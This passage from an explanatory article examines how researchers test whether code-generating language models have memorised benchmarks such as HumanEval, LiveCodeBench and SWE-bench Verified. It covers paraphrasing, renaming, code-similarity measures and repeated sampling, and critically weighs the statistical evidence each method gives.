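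The "vague wording" version replaced precise terms with broader ones and gave functions and variables less informative names. The function `intersperse`, for example, became `place_between`. The "missing requirement" version deleted one condition. The "formatting noise" version added typos and broken punctuation. The reference solutions and tests stayed the same.

Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked whether the new versions followed the instructions. It passed at least 99% of the vague and noisy versions and 85% to 89% of those with a missing requirement. Three researchers reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed with 97% of these judgements. GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were also among the ten models tested, which is not ideal, but the results for the other eight are similar.

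| Change | Average effect on HumanEval | Average effect on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording and new names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Missing requirement | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Formatting noise | About −1 point | −0.4 points |

Only the vague wording comes close to a paraphrase, and it changes both the description and the function's name. For HumanEval, Akli and colleagues also tested a version that reworded the description but kept the name. The average loss, calculated from the models' scores, was 3.9 points, a little over half of the 7.1 lost with both changes. (The study's printed difference for DeepSeek-Coder-33B doesn't match that model's scores.) The effects ranged from a gain of 1.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder-33B to a loss of 11.0 for StarCoder2-15B. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.6 points and GPT-5 mini lost 5.4. The new wording was deliberately less precise,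 so some of these losses probably come from added difficulty.

Deleting a requirement is a different experiment from rewording it, because the benchmark's tests still enforce a condition that the description no longer states. The careless paraphrase that dropped the rule about repeats had the same problem.

The study counts the tasks each model lost and gained, which makes a sign test possible. With vague wording and new names on HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 tasks and gained 1 (p = 0.003). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 9 and gained 7, a difference chance could easily produce. Seven of the ten models have p-values below 0.05, and four remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, none of the ten models has a p-value below 0.05.

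An unchanged average can hide many changed results. GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on LiveCodeBench both before and after the vague rewording, but after it the model failed 62 problems it had previously solved and solved 62 it had previously failed. Akli and colleagues took one answer per problem with the models' randomness turned off. This makes a run repeatable, but a trivial edit can still change the result on a borderline problem, and they acknowledge that some individual changes may reflect this kind of variation.

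The researchers attribute the contrast between the benchmarks mainly to how the descriptions are structured. A HumanEval description is about 231 characters long, while a LiveCodeBench problem repeats much of its information in constraints, examples and format rules. If one part becomes vague, the model can use the others. The researchers also suggest that memorised HumanEval wording contributes, since earlier research found that 8% to 18% of the benchmark overlapped with training datasets. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because HumanEval's descriptions are both shorter and more likely to be in the training data.

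The contrast is partly due to how many tasks each model solved at the start, since a model that already solves nearly all of them can gain little. The shares below are calculated from the published scores and counts for the vague wording.

| Model and benchmark | Solved at first | Then lost | Failed at first | Then gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 157 | 12 (8%) | 7 | 1 (14%) |
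| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | About 539 | 64 (12%) | About 516 | 52 (10%) |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 61 | 24 (39%) | 103 | 11 (11%) |
| CodeLlama-7B, LiveCodeBench | About 85 | 17 (20%) | About 970 | 18 (2%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost a larger share of its solved problems on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval. Its average barely moved on LiveCodeBench because it had more than 500 failures that could turn into passes, compared with seven on HumanEval. The longer descriptions did not visibly help this model keep its solved problems. CodeLlama-7B kept more of its solved problems on LiveCodeBench, so the explanation based on structure may hold for weaker models.

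The study's most unusual finding is that rewording sometimes improved accuracy. In one LiveCodeBench problem, each country has its own currency, and the aim is to finish with as much of the last country's currency as possible. A model worked through the exchanges backwards and got 3 where the answer was 5. When the description used "entities" and "resources" instead, the model worked forwards and passed. Akli and colleagues suggest that the word "currency" had led it to a familiar but unsuitable method. In another problem, a model switched from a wrong shortcut to a correct general algorithm after the upper limit on road lengths was deleted.

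If this explanation is right, memorisation can lower a score as well as raise it. Paraphrasing would then stop a model from recalling both some wrong answers and some correct ones, so the net change in score would understate how much the model relied on recall.

The evidence for the mechanism is still thin. Akli and colleagues identified the causes by reading prompts and programs after they knew which had passed, and they describe the work as exploratory. They also point to 69 LiveCodeBench problems where vague wording turned a failure into a pass for at least two models. But the ten models made 411 such gains in total, and if these were spread at random across the 1,055 problems, about 60 problems would have two or more. When requirements were missing, 27 problems had two or more gains, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The overlap between models is weak evidence that particular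 words were misleading them. Running each version many times on the selected problems would be a better test.

### Two readings of a small effect

When a careful paraphrase barely changes a model's score, the model may have relied little on recall, or it may have recalled the solutions just as well from the new wording.

These cases can produce the same drop, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a model trained with and without the benchmark. Suppose recall adds B points to the original score, a share k of that benefit survives the paraphrase, and rewriting itself lowers the score by c points. The drop is then c + (1 − k) × B. If c is zero, a 1-point drop could mean that recall added 1 point and none of it survived, or that recall added 20 points and 95% of it survived.

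The SWE-bench Verified results show that the second possibility is realistic. Before rewording the issues, Chen and colleagues gave models parts of each description without access to the code, and human experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model produced such details, for example the names of the affected files, for more than 65% of the issues. Yet rewording the issues changed scores by at most 2 points, so a small paraphrase effect doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the tasks. The results don't show how much recall had raised the scores, because a model may remember a file name without needing it to fix the bug.

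A reworded HumanEval task also usually keeps its function name, signature and worked examples, and a model could recognise the task from any one of these. When Akli and colleagues changed the function names as well as the wording, the average loss of accuracy on HumanEval nearly doubled, though the less informative names may also have made the tasks harder.

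## Renaming variables, functions and files

Renaming the variables, functions and files in a task removes cues that a paraphrase usually leaves in place. But it also removes information that any programmer would use, so a lower score after renaming may reflect memorisation, the loss of that information, or both.

### Cue or information

*Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the output of a short program. The program takes a list of three lists, alters the second and third, and returns the first, `[395, 666, 7, 4]`. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered correctly when the variable had its original name, `lists`, but answered with a single integer when Guan and colleagues renamed it `var1`.

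Guan and colleagues suggest that the original name may have helped because it was in the training data. But `lists` also describes what the variable contains, and `var1[0]` looks more like a request for a single item. A model that had never seen the program could make the same mistake.

Different kinds of new name replace this ordinary information with different things.

| New name | Example | Effect on ordinary information |
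|---|---|---|
| Random string | `H`, for height, becomes a 32-character code | Removes it and makes the name hard to copy |
| Shuffled names | `H` now means width and `W` means height | Replaces it with false information |
| Letter or placeholder | `H` becomes `a`, or `lists` becomes `var1` | Removes it |
| Synonym | `encoded` becomes `ciphered` | Keeps most of it |
| Meaningful name from another subject | `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite` | Replaces it with different information |

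Replacing names with synonyms probably adds the least difficulty, but synonyms also stay closest to the names the model may remember. Random strings have no connection to the old names, but they can confuse even a model that has memorised nothing.

### Why a rename has to be consistent

Renaming a program's variables doesn't affect how it runs, provided each variable keeps the same name throughout. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) contrasts this consistent renaming with scrambling, which picks a new name separately for every occurrence. For example, if a loop steps through the characters of a string, consistent renaming may give its counter an odd name, but the code still starts, tests and advances the same counter. After scrambling, the step that should advance the counter changes a different variable, so the loop no longer works. A model's failure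 on a scrambled benchmark task therefore doesn't show whether it had memorised the original, because scrambling also changes what the program does.

Consistent renaming and scrambling are easy to mix up. Asjad meant to scramble the names, but the first version of the software renamed them consistently. A full draft of the paper already contained conclusions based on the result when an outside reader's comments exposed the error. Asjad then added a check that counts how many pairs of matching references still match after the names are changed. All of them did after consistent renaming, compared with 28% after the corrected scrambling, about what chance would produce.

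Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to suggest readable names for decompiled code, which is C code that a tool reconstructs from a finished program after the original names have been lost. Renaming or scrambling the placeholder names had no detectable effect on how closely the suggestions matched the originals, even for 20 functions that the models can't have memorised because Asjad wrote them for the study and kept them private. The experiment could have missed an effect worth about a quarter of the realistic range of scores, and placeholders such as `param_1` carry little information to begin with. Still, the models evidently worked out suitable names from the rest of the code, such as its operations and loops. A model might recognise a memorised program in the same way, and renaming would then not stop it from recalling the solution.

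### Early experiments on descriptions

Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) suspected that a model might use the variable names in a problem description to retrieve a solution. For *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, they took beginners' problems from Aizu Online Judge, a site that grades programming exercises, and changed the variable names in up to ten of them. Codex wrote 20 programs for each version.

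| New names in the description | Problems | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 10 | 54.9% | 34.0% | 20.9 points |
| Shuffled names | 9 | 52.0% | 32.8% | 19.2 points |
| Letters such as `a`, `b`, `c` | 10 | 54.6% | 42.0% | 12.6 points |

All three drops were statistically significant. Replacing ordinary words with synonyms, such as "print" with "output", changed scores by −1.5 to +2.5 points, and none of those changes was significant. Codex seems to have depended more on names than on wording, although each rewording changed only one term and some terms appeared in just two problems.

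The drop with letters is the hardest to explain by confusion alone, because letters are short and common, and the description still states what each one stands for. Renaming could stop the model from recalling the task, or it could remove a convention such as `H` for height, which helps a reader keep track of the quantities.

Random strings cause problems of their own. Codex's software split each one into about 20 pieces on average, and the share of its programs that used the names in the description fell from 73% to 10%. Using different names doesn't make a program fail, because the tests check only the output. But Shirafuji and colleagues also replaced the text a program had to print with random strings. On a task that originally asked for "Hello World", Codex's success rate fell from 93% to 70%. Across these tasks, a few of its programs tried to generate the string with a hash function,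 as if it were encoded text. Printing a given string requires no algorithm, so the odd-looking string itself probably caused some of these failures.

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, replaced each function name in HumanEval and MBPP with `func`, including in the worked examples. In other versions they removed the examples, or deleted keywords whose meaning could be recovered from the rest of the task. These are the HumanEval pass@1 scores for four of the models, averaged over ten runs.

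| Model | Original | Name becomes `func` | Keywords deleted | Examples removed | `func` and keywords deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 49.4% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| CodeGen 6B | 26.1% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| Bloom 176B | 16.4% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 10.3% |
| InCoder 6B | 15.2% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

Across models and benchmarks, changing the name alone lowered scores by an average of 19% of their original value. Mouselinos and colleagues took this as confirmation of memorisation, but the results for Codex point at least partly to another explanation. Its score fell by 4.9 points when the name was changed and 12.3 when keywords were deleted, but by 25.2 when both were done, well over the sum of the separate drops. Codex apparently used either the name or the keywords to make up for the loss of the other, as a careful human reader would. The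 other three models in the table don't show this pattern.

To check that their changes were mild, Mouselinos and colleagues compared the log of the probability that Codex assigns to each task's text (its log-likelihood) before and after the change. Replacing the function name with `func` changed the log-likelihood by only about 1.5%. By this measure, the new text was still natural, but the task could still be harder to solve.

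Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about difficulty. They trained CodeParrot, a small open model, on altered MBPP tasks and tested it on HumanEval. Before training, with 100 attempts per task, it solved 17.8% of the original tasks and 12.5% of those with the function renamed to `func`. After training, it still solved 17.8% of the originals but 13.8% of the renamed ones. Training on unaltered MBPP tasks made no difference. Practice on other tasks had recovered about a quarter of the loss, which suggests that this part was probably due to unfamiliarity with tasks that lack a helpful name.

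### SchrodingerRepo

The largest test of renaming is SchrodingerRepo, the system Chen and colleagues used to reword the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Rewording is the first of SchrodingerRepo's four levels of change.

The second level renames the project's classes, functions, module-level variables, files and folders, but leaves Python's own names and those of outside libraries alone. It splits names into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere. In Django, if `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The files on disk don't change. A translator shows the model the new names in both the issue and the code, and converts the model's commands back to the original names before running them. This means the benchmark's original tests can still be used to grade the result.

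The third level changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file. The fourth rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Chen and colleagues applied these two levels only to files or passages that the human fix had changed. They kept a version only if the tests that passed before the rewrite still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also compared 100 sampled tasks at each level with the originals.

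The models used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands, and could take at most 250 actions per task. Chen and colleagues made three versions of every task at each level and averaged the results.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
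| New order within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score as much as all four changes together, while for GPT-5.4-mini the other changes added nearly five points to the drop.

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had the biggest drop under all four changes, 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues ran it on only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of memorisation, so its drop isn't directly comparable with the others. Comparing one model's drop on those 300 tasks with its drop on the remaining 200 would better test whether scores fall more on memorised tasks.

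They picked the 300 using their recall experiment, in which human experts revealed each issue to a model in stages. The model first received the task's ID and a few general details. After each round, the experts compared its answer with hidden details of the real fix, then either revealed more specific details of the issue or pressed the model for a more concrete answer.

The experts recorded whether a model had recalled nothing, the affected files or names, the logic of the fix, or lines of the fix or its tests. Every model produced lines of the fix or test details on more than 18% of the tasks. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the figure of more than 65% for recall of any kind, because someone who knows Django well can often guess which file a bug is in but would find it much harder to reproduce the changed lines. Running the same procedure on issues newer than the models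 would show how often they guess correctly without having seen the answer.

Even when renaming didn't cause a failure, the models took more actions. Under all four changes, the average number of actions rose by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and reading code.

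One Django issue concerns a user's `get_FOO_display()` method, which Django overwrites with its own version. With the original names, the model searched Django's `models` folder for methods of that form and found the faulty code almost at once. In the renamed project, the equivalent methods were named `render_%s_label` and were in `storage_engine/object_models`. The model listed folders, read tests and built a small reproduction of the bug before finding the same fix. It took 37 actions with the original names and 217 after renaming, close to the limit of 250. Renaming may therefore make the model run out of actions on some tasks it would otherwise solve.

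The model may have remembered this particular issue, but knowing how Django's code is organised would be enough to explain the fast search. Such knowledge is useful in real work, and a programmer who has used Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it. The 6 to 7 points lost to renaming may therefore reflect less use of memorised fixes, less use of general knowledge about the project, and the added difficulty of unfamiliar names such as `LedgerSuite`, which suggests accounting and doesn't help a model find database code.

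### How much 19 solved tasks can reveal

To check whether the changes made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of software issues. The tasks were all created after the model's release, so it can't have memorised their fixes, and any drop in its score would come from added difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with the original projects and with all four changes. Chen and colleagues concluded that the changes do not make the tasks harder to solve.

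Nineteen solved tasks are too few to support that. With one run of each version, the smallest significant drop under a two-sided sign test is six tasks lost and none gained, which is 5.5 points, or nearly a third of the solved tasks. Even if the model gained no tasks, the true loss would have to be close to 40% of the solved tasks, or almost 7 points, to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

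On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or 24% of its score. If the changes made the new tasks harder by the same proportion, the model would lose four or five of the 19 it solved, and the control would probably not detect it. Even an unchanged score wouldn't rule out such a loss. If the model lost three tasks and gained three others, the 95% interval would extend 4.4 points in each direction, which would include a 24% loss (4.1 points).

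The control makes a loss of 11 points on the new tasks very unlikely, since that would mean losing 12 of the 19 tasks the model solved. But a model that starts at 17% has far fewer points to lose than one that starts at 47%. Those 19 tasks may also be the easiest, which unfamiliar names are least likely to affect.

The number of actions is more informative, because all 110 tasks contribute to it. It rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on SWE-bench Verified, while the amount of text the model read rose by 22% and 255%, respectively. Most of the extra searching on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to come from losing something familiar. The smaller increases on the new tasks suggest that the changes also create some extra work when the model can't have memorised the fix. But we can't tell from this contrast whether the model had memorised the older tasks or simply knew those projects better.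 Chen and colleagues found that effort rose more in long-established, widely used projects, which fits both explanations.

### Reading code without its names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested what models lose when they read finished code with its names removed. They used solutions to LiveCodeBench problems and their own benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, which changes the names in ClassEval's Python classes.

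In one task, models had to summarise the purpose of code. GPT-4o recognised a class called `MinesweeperGame` as the game Minesweeper, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Its average score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, but the pattern is plausible. A model can identify the game from the name `MinesweeperGame` without having memorised the code, so most of the drop probably comes from losing the information in the names. On LiveCodeBench solutions, where the median variable name is about two characters long, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

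Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which depends only on what the code does. They tried four kinds of new name on 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench solutions, with these results.

| Model | Original | Numbered placeholders | Look-alike strings | Names from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
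| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues attribute the losses to models using familiar names to retrieve memorised patterns. But all four kinds of renaming remove the original names, so losing those names can't explain why their effects differ widely. Llama 4 Maverick lost 4.7 points when the names were misleading and 23.8 when they were strings of look-alike characters. The look-alike strings gave every model in the table its lowest score, probably because they are hard to tell apart.

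Le and colleagues got better evidence of recall by giving the programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs, then counting how often a model still answered with the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 2 times with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. Few of these matches are likely to be coincidences, because the test excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. GPT-4o's and Llama 4 Maverick's recall therefore apparently depended only partly on the original names.

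### When scores hold steady or rise

Renaming doesn't always lower scores. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, replaced variable names with synonyms in Python functions from 2021, which were old enough to be in the training data of the eight models they tested. The models had to complete each function's last line. Three models did slightly worse, one stayed the same and four improved, with changes from −1.4 to +3.7 points. GitHub Copilot gained the most. The sample had 384 functions, so a change of one point is about four functions and could easily be chance.

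Cao and colleagues chose synonyms because arbitrary names would have removed hints that the models legitimately needed. But even synonyms can mislead, as when their software changed `encoded` to `ciphered` for a video file stored as text, although nothing in the code was secret.

In the same study, all eight models scored between 1.7 and 11.4 points higher when `for` loops were converted into `while` loops, or the reverse. Only functions with loops could be converted, but Cao and colleagues compared the scores on these functions with those on the full sample, so the functions with loops may have had easier last lines.

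Guan and colleagues' comparisons have the same weakness, but it hardly matters for CRUXEval, where they could rename variables in 785 of the 800 programs. Names such as `var1` lowered the scores of seven of their ten models by 1 to 2 points, and short random strings lowered them by 1 to 3. The other three models, from the StarCoder2 family, had not been trained to follow instructions and lost 5 to 21 points. On a test of translating Python programs into Java, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini both gained about 2 points with either kind of name. Guan and colleagues could rename variables in only 150 of those 200 programs, so leaving out the other 50 may explain the gains.

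Measuring textual overlap can make renaming look more effective than it is. In *CODECLEANER*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed three variable names in one function from `current_row` style to `currentRow` style, which cut its exact overlap with a large collection of training code from 41% to 21%. A model would have little trouble connecting the two spellings. Overlap measures only the text, so it can't show whether a model still recognises the function.

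Guan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on CRUXEval itself, which roughly tripled its score on the benchmark. They then gave it programs with random variable names, converted loops and numbers rewritten as arithmetic expressions, such as `7 - 2` for 5. On these programs, it did hardly better than the same model without the extra training. They didn't test renaming alone, so how much of the lost advantage was due to the new names is unknown.

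## What the details of the generated code reveal

Suppose a researcher changes the name `scores` to `points` everywhere in a task, and the model's program still calls its list `scores`. The program passes the tests, so the pass rate looks normal. But `scores` is no longer in the prompt, so the model may have remembered it.

Every correct program contains many surface choices, which are details the task leaves open, such as the name of a list. Most tests ignore them. Comparing these choices can reveal memorisation that accuracy scores don't show, provided the researcher knows how often a model that hadn't memorised the task would make the same choices.

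### Which details to compare

| Surface choice | Example | When a match is a useful clue |
|---|---|---|
| Variable and function names | `scores` where the prompt now has `points` | The old name is unusual |
| Library calls | `heapq.nlargest` instead of `sorted` | Few programmers would use that function here |
| Order of steps | Removing repeats before sorting or after | Several orders work equally well |
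| Comments | A sentence copied from the old solution | The comment is long or contains a mistake |
| Constants | A limit of 997 where any large number would do | Nothing in the task leads to that value |
| Input and output formats | Reading the length of a list before the list itself | The prompt no longer gives the format |

OpenAI found several of these details when it tested whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. One Django issue is a request that the login code not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of the issue's title, which mentions only the username. It wrote the exact condition from the human fix, which also checks for a missing password.

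Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a two-line comment from Astropy, an astronomy library. The comment was in Astropy's code before the fix, which deleted it, so the quotation shows that Opus had memorised the library's source code, but not necessarily the fix.

Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected pattern for valid usernames, which uses `\Z` to reject a trailing line break. This is the standard way to do it in Python, so a model that had read the issue could easily have written the same pattern without remembering it. Gemini was not shown the issue, so the match is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

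OpenAI got these answers by asking the models to recite. In a rewriting test, the researcher looks for the same kinds of detail in ordinary attempts at the task.

### Measuring the overlap

The three programs below all return the second-highest distinct value in a list. The first represents a solution that a model may have memorised. The other two are answers the model might give after a researcher renames `pick_second` to `get_second` and `scores` to `points` in the prompt.

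| Line | Old solution | Same steps, new names | Different steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def pick_second(scores):` | `def get_second(points):` | `def get_second(points):` |
| 2 | `unique = set(scores)` | `distinct = set(points)` | `scores = set(points)` |
| 3 | `ordered = sorted(unique)` | `ranked = sorted(distinct)` | `scores.remove(max(scores))` |
| 4 | `return ordered[-2]` | `return ranked[-2]` | `return max(scores)` |

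Three measures of overlap with the old solution give different pictures.

| Measure | Same steps, new names | Different steps |
|---|---|---|
| Removed names that reappear | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Edit similarity | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Syntax-tree similarity | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Edit similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of tokens (names, numbers and symbols) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one program into the other, and L is the number of tokens in the longer program. The old solution has 24 tokens. Changing its names replaces seven tokens, so its similarity to the renamed version is 1 − 7/24, or about 0.71, even though the two programs do the same thing.

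A syntax tree represents a program's structure. An assignment, for example, branches into a name and the value it receives. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes for research on code models, gives the usual formula for comparing two trees. It divides the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the number of nodes in the larger tree, then subtracts the result from 1.

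All three programs have 19 nodes in a simplified version of Python's syntax tree. If each node records only its type, such as "name" or "call", changing the names leaves the tree unchanged and the similarity is 1.00. If the nodes also record the names, seven nodes differ and the similarity falls to 0.63. The program with different steps also scores 0.63 when names are left out, so researchers need to report whether they included names.

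Averaging similarity over the whole program can hide a single revealing detail. The program with different steps has the lowest edit and tree similarity, but it is the only one in which `scores` reappears.

Agreement between repeated samples can be measured without the solution to the original task. If a model writes one program four times and a different one once, 6 of the 10 possible pairs are identical. Taking the same measurement on the unchanged prompt shows how much the model's code varies when the task hasn't been rewritten.

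In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) used syntax-tree similarity to compare code generated from original and altered prompts. They gave four models 20 older problems from LeetCode (a coding practice site), 20 problems that appeared there in March 2025, and 22 tasks of their own. As they added typos or replaced words with synonyms, the models' code changed least on the older LeetCode problems and most on their own tasks. They concluded that the models recognised the older problems from weak cues.

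In this experiment, unchanged code is the sign of memorisation, whereas in an accuracy test the sign is a lower score. Both can be right, because the code should stay the same if the model still recalls the solution after the prompt changes, and may differ if it doesn't. But code for the older problems may also stay the same because those problems have more standard solutions. Paleyes and colleagues deliberately made their own tasks open-ended, and two answers to the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only about 0.7, so part of the difference between the sets existed before any prompt was changed.

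### Codex and the missing instructions

In an early study, *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) tested Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a site that sets programming exercises and grades answers with its own tests. Codex solved 111 on its first attempt and the other four within a few more. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the descriptions to see whether Codex would recall the original details.

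| Prompt | Problems | Solved | What Karmakar and colleagues expected without memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 115 | 115 (100%) | High |
| No input or output format | 100 | 84 (84%) | Low |
| First sentence only, with no objective | 88 | 33 (38%) | Low |
| Changed objective | 20 | 3 (15%) | High |

HackerRank's tests feed each program its input as text and check what it prints, so a program with the right logic fails if it reads or prints the data in the wrong format. Karmakar and colleagues removed the format instructions from 100 problems, leaving out 15 others that had none or didn't need them. Codex still matched the format in 84 of the 100.

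For the next experiment, they cut each problem description to its first sentence and excluded 27 problems whose first sentence gave an objective. One remaining prompt said only that Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark and passed every test, which means it also read the spreadsheet in the right format.

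When Karmakar and colleagues changed the objective, Codex failed 17 of 20 problems and often gave the old solution. For example, when asked for the product of the numbers in a set, it returned the program for their sum. The researchers do not report how many of the 17 failures repeated the old solution.

They took all three results as clear signs of memorisation, but the 84 matched formats are the least convincing of the three, because exercises on one site tend to follow the same conventions. A model that had learned how HackerRank usually presents a list could predict the format of a problem that was not in its training data.

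Codex could also have arrived at an average by guessing, since that is an obvious thing to calculate from a list of marks. Lucky guesses are a less plausible explanation for all 33 solutions, particularly because Codex also reproduced comments and HackerRank's starter code when the prompt gave it no reason to write either.

Some of the failures on changed objectives may reflect the difficulty of the new task. Karmakar and colleagues changed a HumanEval task that asks for XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Codex solved the original but failed when they asked for NAND or XNOR, which are less common. Codex had not trained on HumanEval, so memory of that task is an unlikely cause. The return of the old program in the sum and product example is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a product is hardly more difficult than a sum.

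The study had no comparison group, such as new problems in HackerRank's style, to show how often Codex could guess a format or an objective.

### When convention explains the match

Two programmers may independently choose the same name because it is the obvious one. In TLA+, a language for specifying systems, `TypeOK` is the usual name for a check on variable types, so using it unprompted does not show that a model remembers a particular task.

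In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) measured how often programmers choose the same name by describing programming situations to 234 developers and students and asking them to name the variables and functions. If a share pᵢ of people choose name i, the probability that two of them agree is the sum of pᵢ² over all the names. The median probability was 6.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 64.6%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) later found a median of 6.0%.

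A match with the old name is stronger evidence of memorisation when people rarely choose that name independently. Suppose a model that has memorised a task has a 90% chance of using the old name. In one of Feitelson and colleagues' questions, 80% of people chose the same name for the structure that stores a maze. If a model with no memory of the task chose it at the same rate, a match would multiply the odds of memorisation by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. For a constant in a question about credit-card benefits, the most popular name was chosen by only 4.5% of people, so a match on that name would multiply the odds by 20.

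The probabilities of several matches in one program can't simply be multiplied together, because names tend to come in sets. A programmer who calls one counter `even_count` will probably call the other `odd_count`.

The wording of a description also affects the names people choose. Most of Feitelson and colleagues' participants spoke Hebrew and English, and some read the questions in Hebrew. When the English version used the word "benefit", nearly everyone who read it used that word in the names they chose. Those who read the Hebrew version also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". A paraphrase could change a model's names in the same way, so new names after rewording don't show that the model had relied on memory for the original version.

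Models' naming habits need to be measured separately from people's. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) hid the variable names in 200 C++ functions and asked Llama 3.1 8B to restore them. The model gave the exact original name 6.1% of the time, or 10.4% with three examples in the prompt. It tended to suggest generic names such as `data` and `value`, so a match on a generic name is weak evidence of memorisation.

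Asjad measured how close two models' suggested names for decompiled code came to the real names, compared with a chance level based on the words each model tends to use. On Asjad's private functions, the models beat chance by 0.072 and 0.105 on the study's similarity scale, compared with 0.110 and 0.137 on well-known textbook functions. The margin on the private functions, which the models can't have memorised, was about two-thirds to three-quarters of the textbook margin. The rest could come from memory, or textbook functions may have more predictable names.

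The best baseline is a similar model that never trained on the task but receives the same rewritten prompt. If the tested model uses a name from the original task in 30 of 100 programs and the comparison model uses it in 12, only the excess of 18 is evidence of memory. Solutions by programmers who haven't seen the original can substitute for the comparison model, but their habits may differ from a model's.

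Benchmark creators can also put an arbitrary name such as `violet_anchor_73` in the solutions before publication. A model that later writes this name without seeing it in the prompt has almost certainly trained on a copy. It is too late to add such a marker once a benchmark has spread, but accidental oddities like the misspelling "examble" in HumanEval serve the same purpose.

Agreement between different models gives a rough idea of how alike independent answers are. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked 15 models to implement well-known algorithms. Across 2,625 pairs of programs for 25 problems, the average text similarity was 0.21 and no two programs were identical. In a separate comparison of 2,215 pairs, 80% used the same underlying approach. On tasks like these, a shared approach is very little evidence that a model memorised a particular solution,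 while nearly identical text would be unusual. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that outputs alone can't fully separate recalling an algorithm from working it out.

### When a model keeps giving the same answer

Repeated sampling can show that a model's answer is unusually fixed, without access to the training data or the old solution. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) based a test on this idea in *Generalization or Memorization*. The model first generates an answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then answers the same prompt many more times with some randomness. The test calculates the share of these later answers whose edit distance from the first is at most 5% of the longest answer's length. A high share suggests memorisation.

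Dong and colleagues argued that matching answers are very unlikely without memorisation. If each token has a 95% probability, the chance of repeating a particular 100-token text is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But that chance depends heavily on how long and how predictable the program is. HumanEval solutions average only 69 tokens. A model would repeat a solution of that length about 3% of the time at 95% per token, and about half the time at 99%. A capable model may repeatedly write `return [i + 1 for i in l]` because it is the natural answer.

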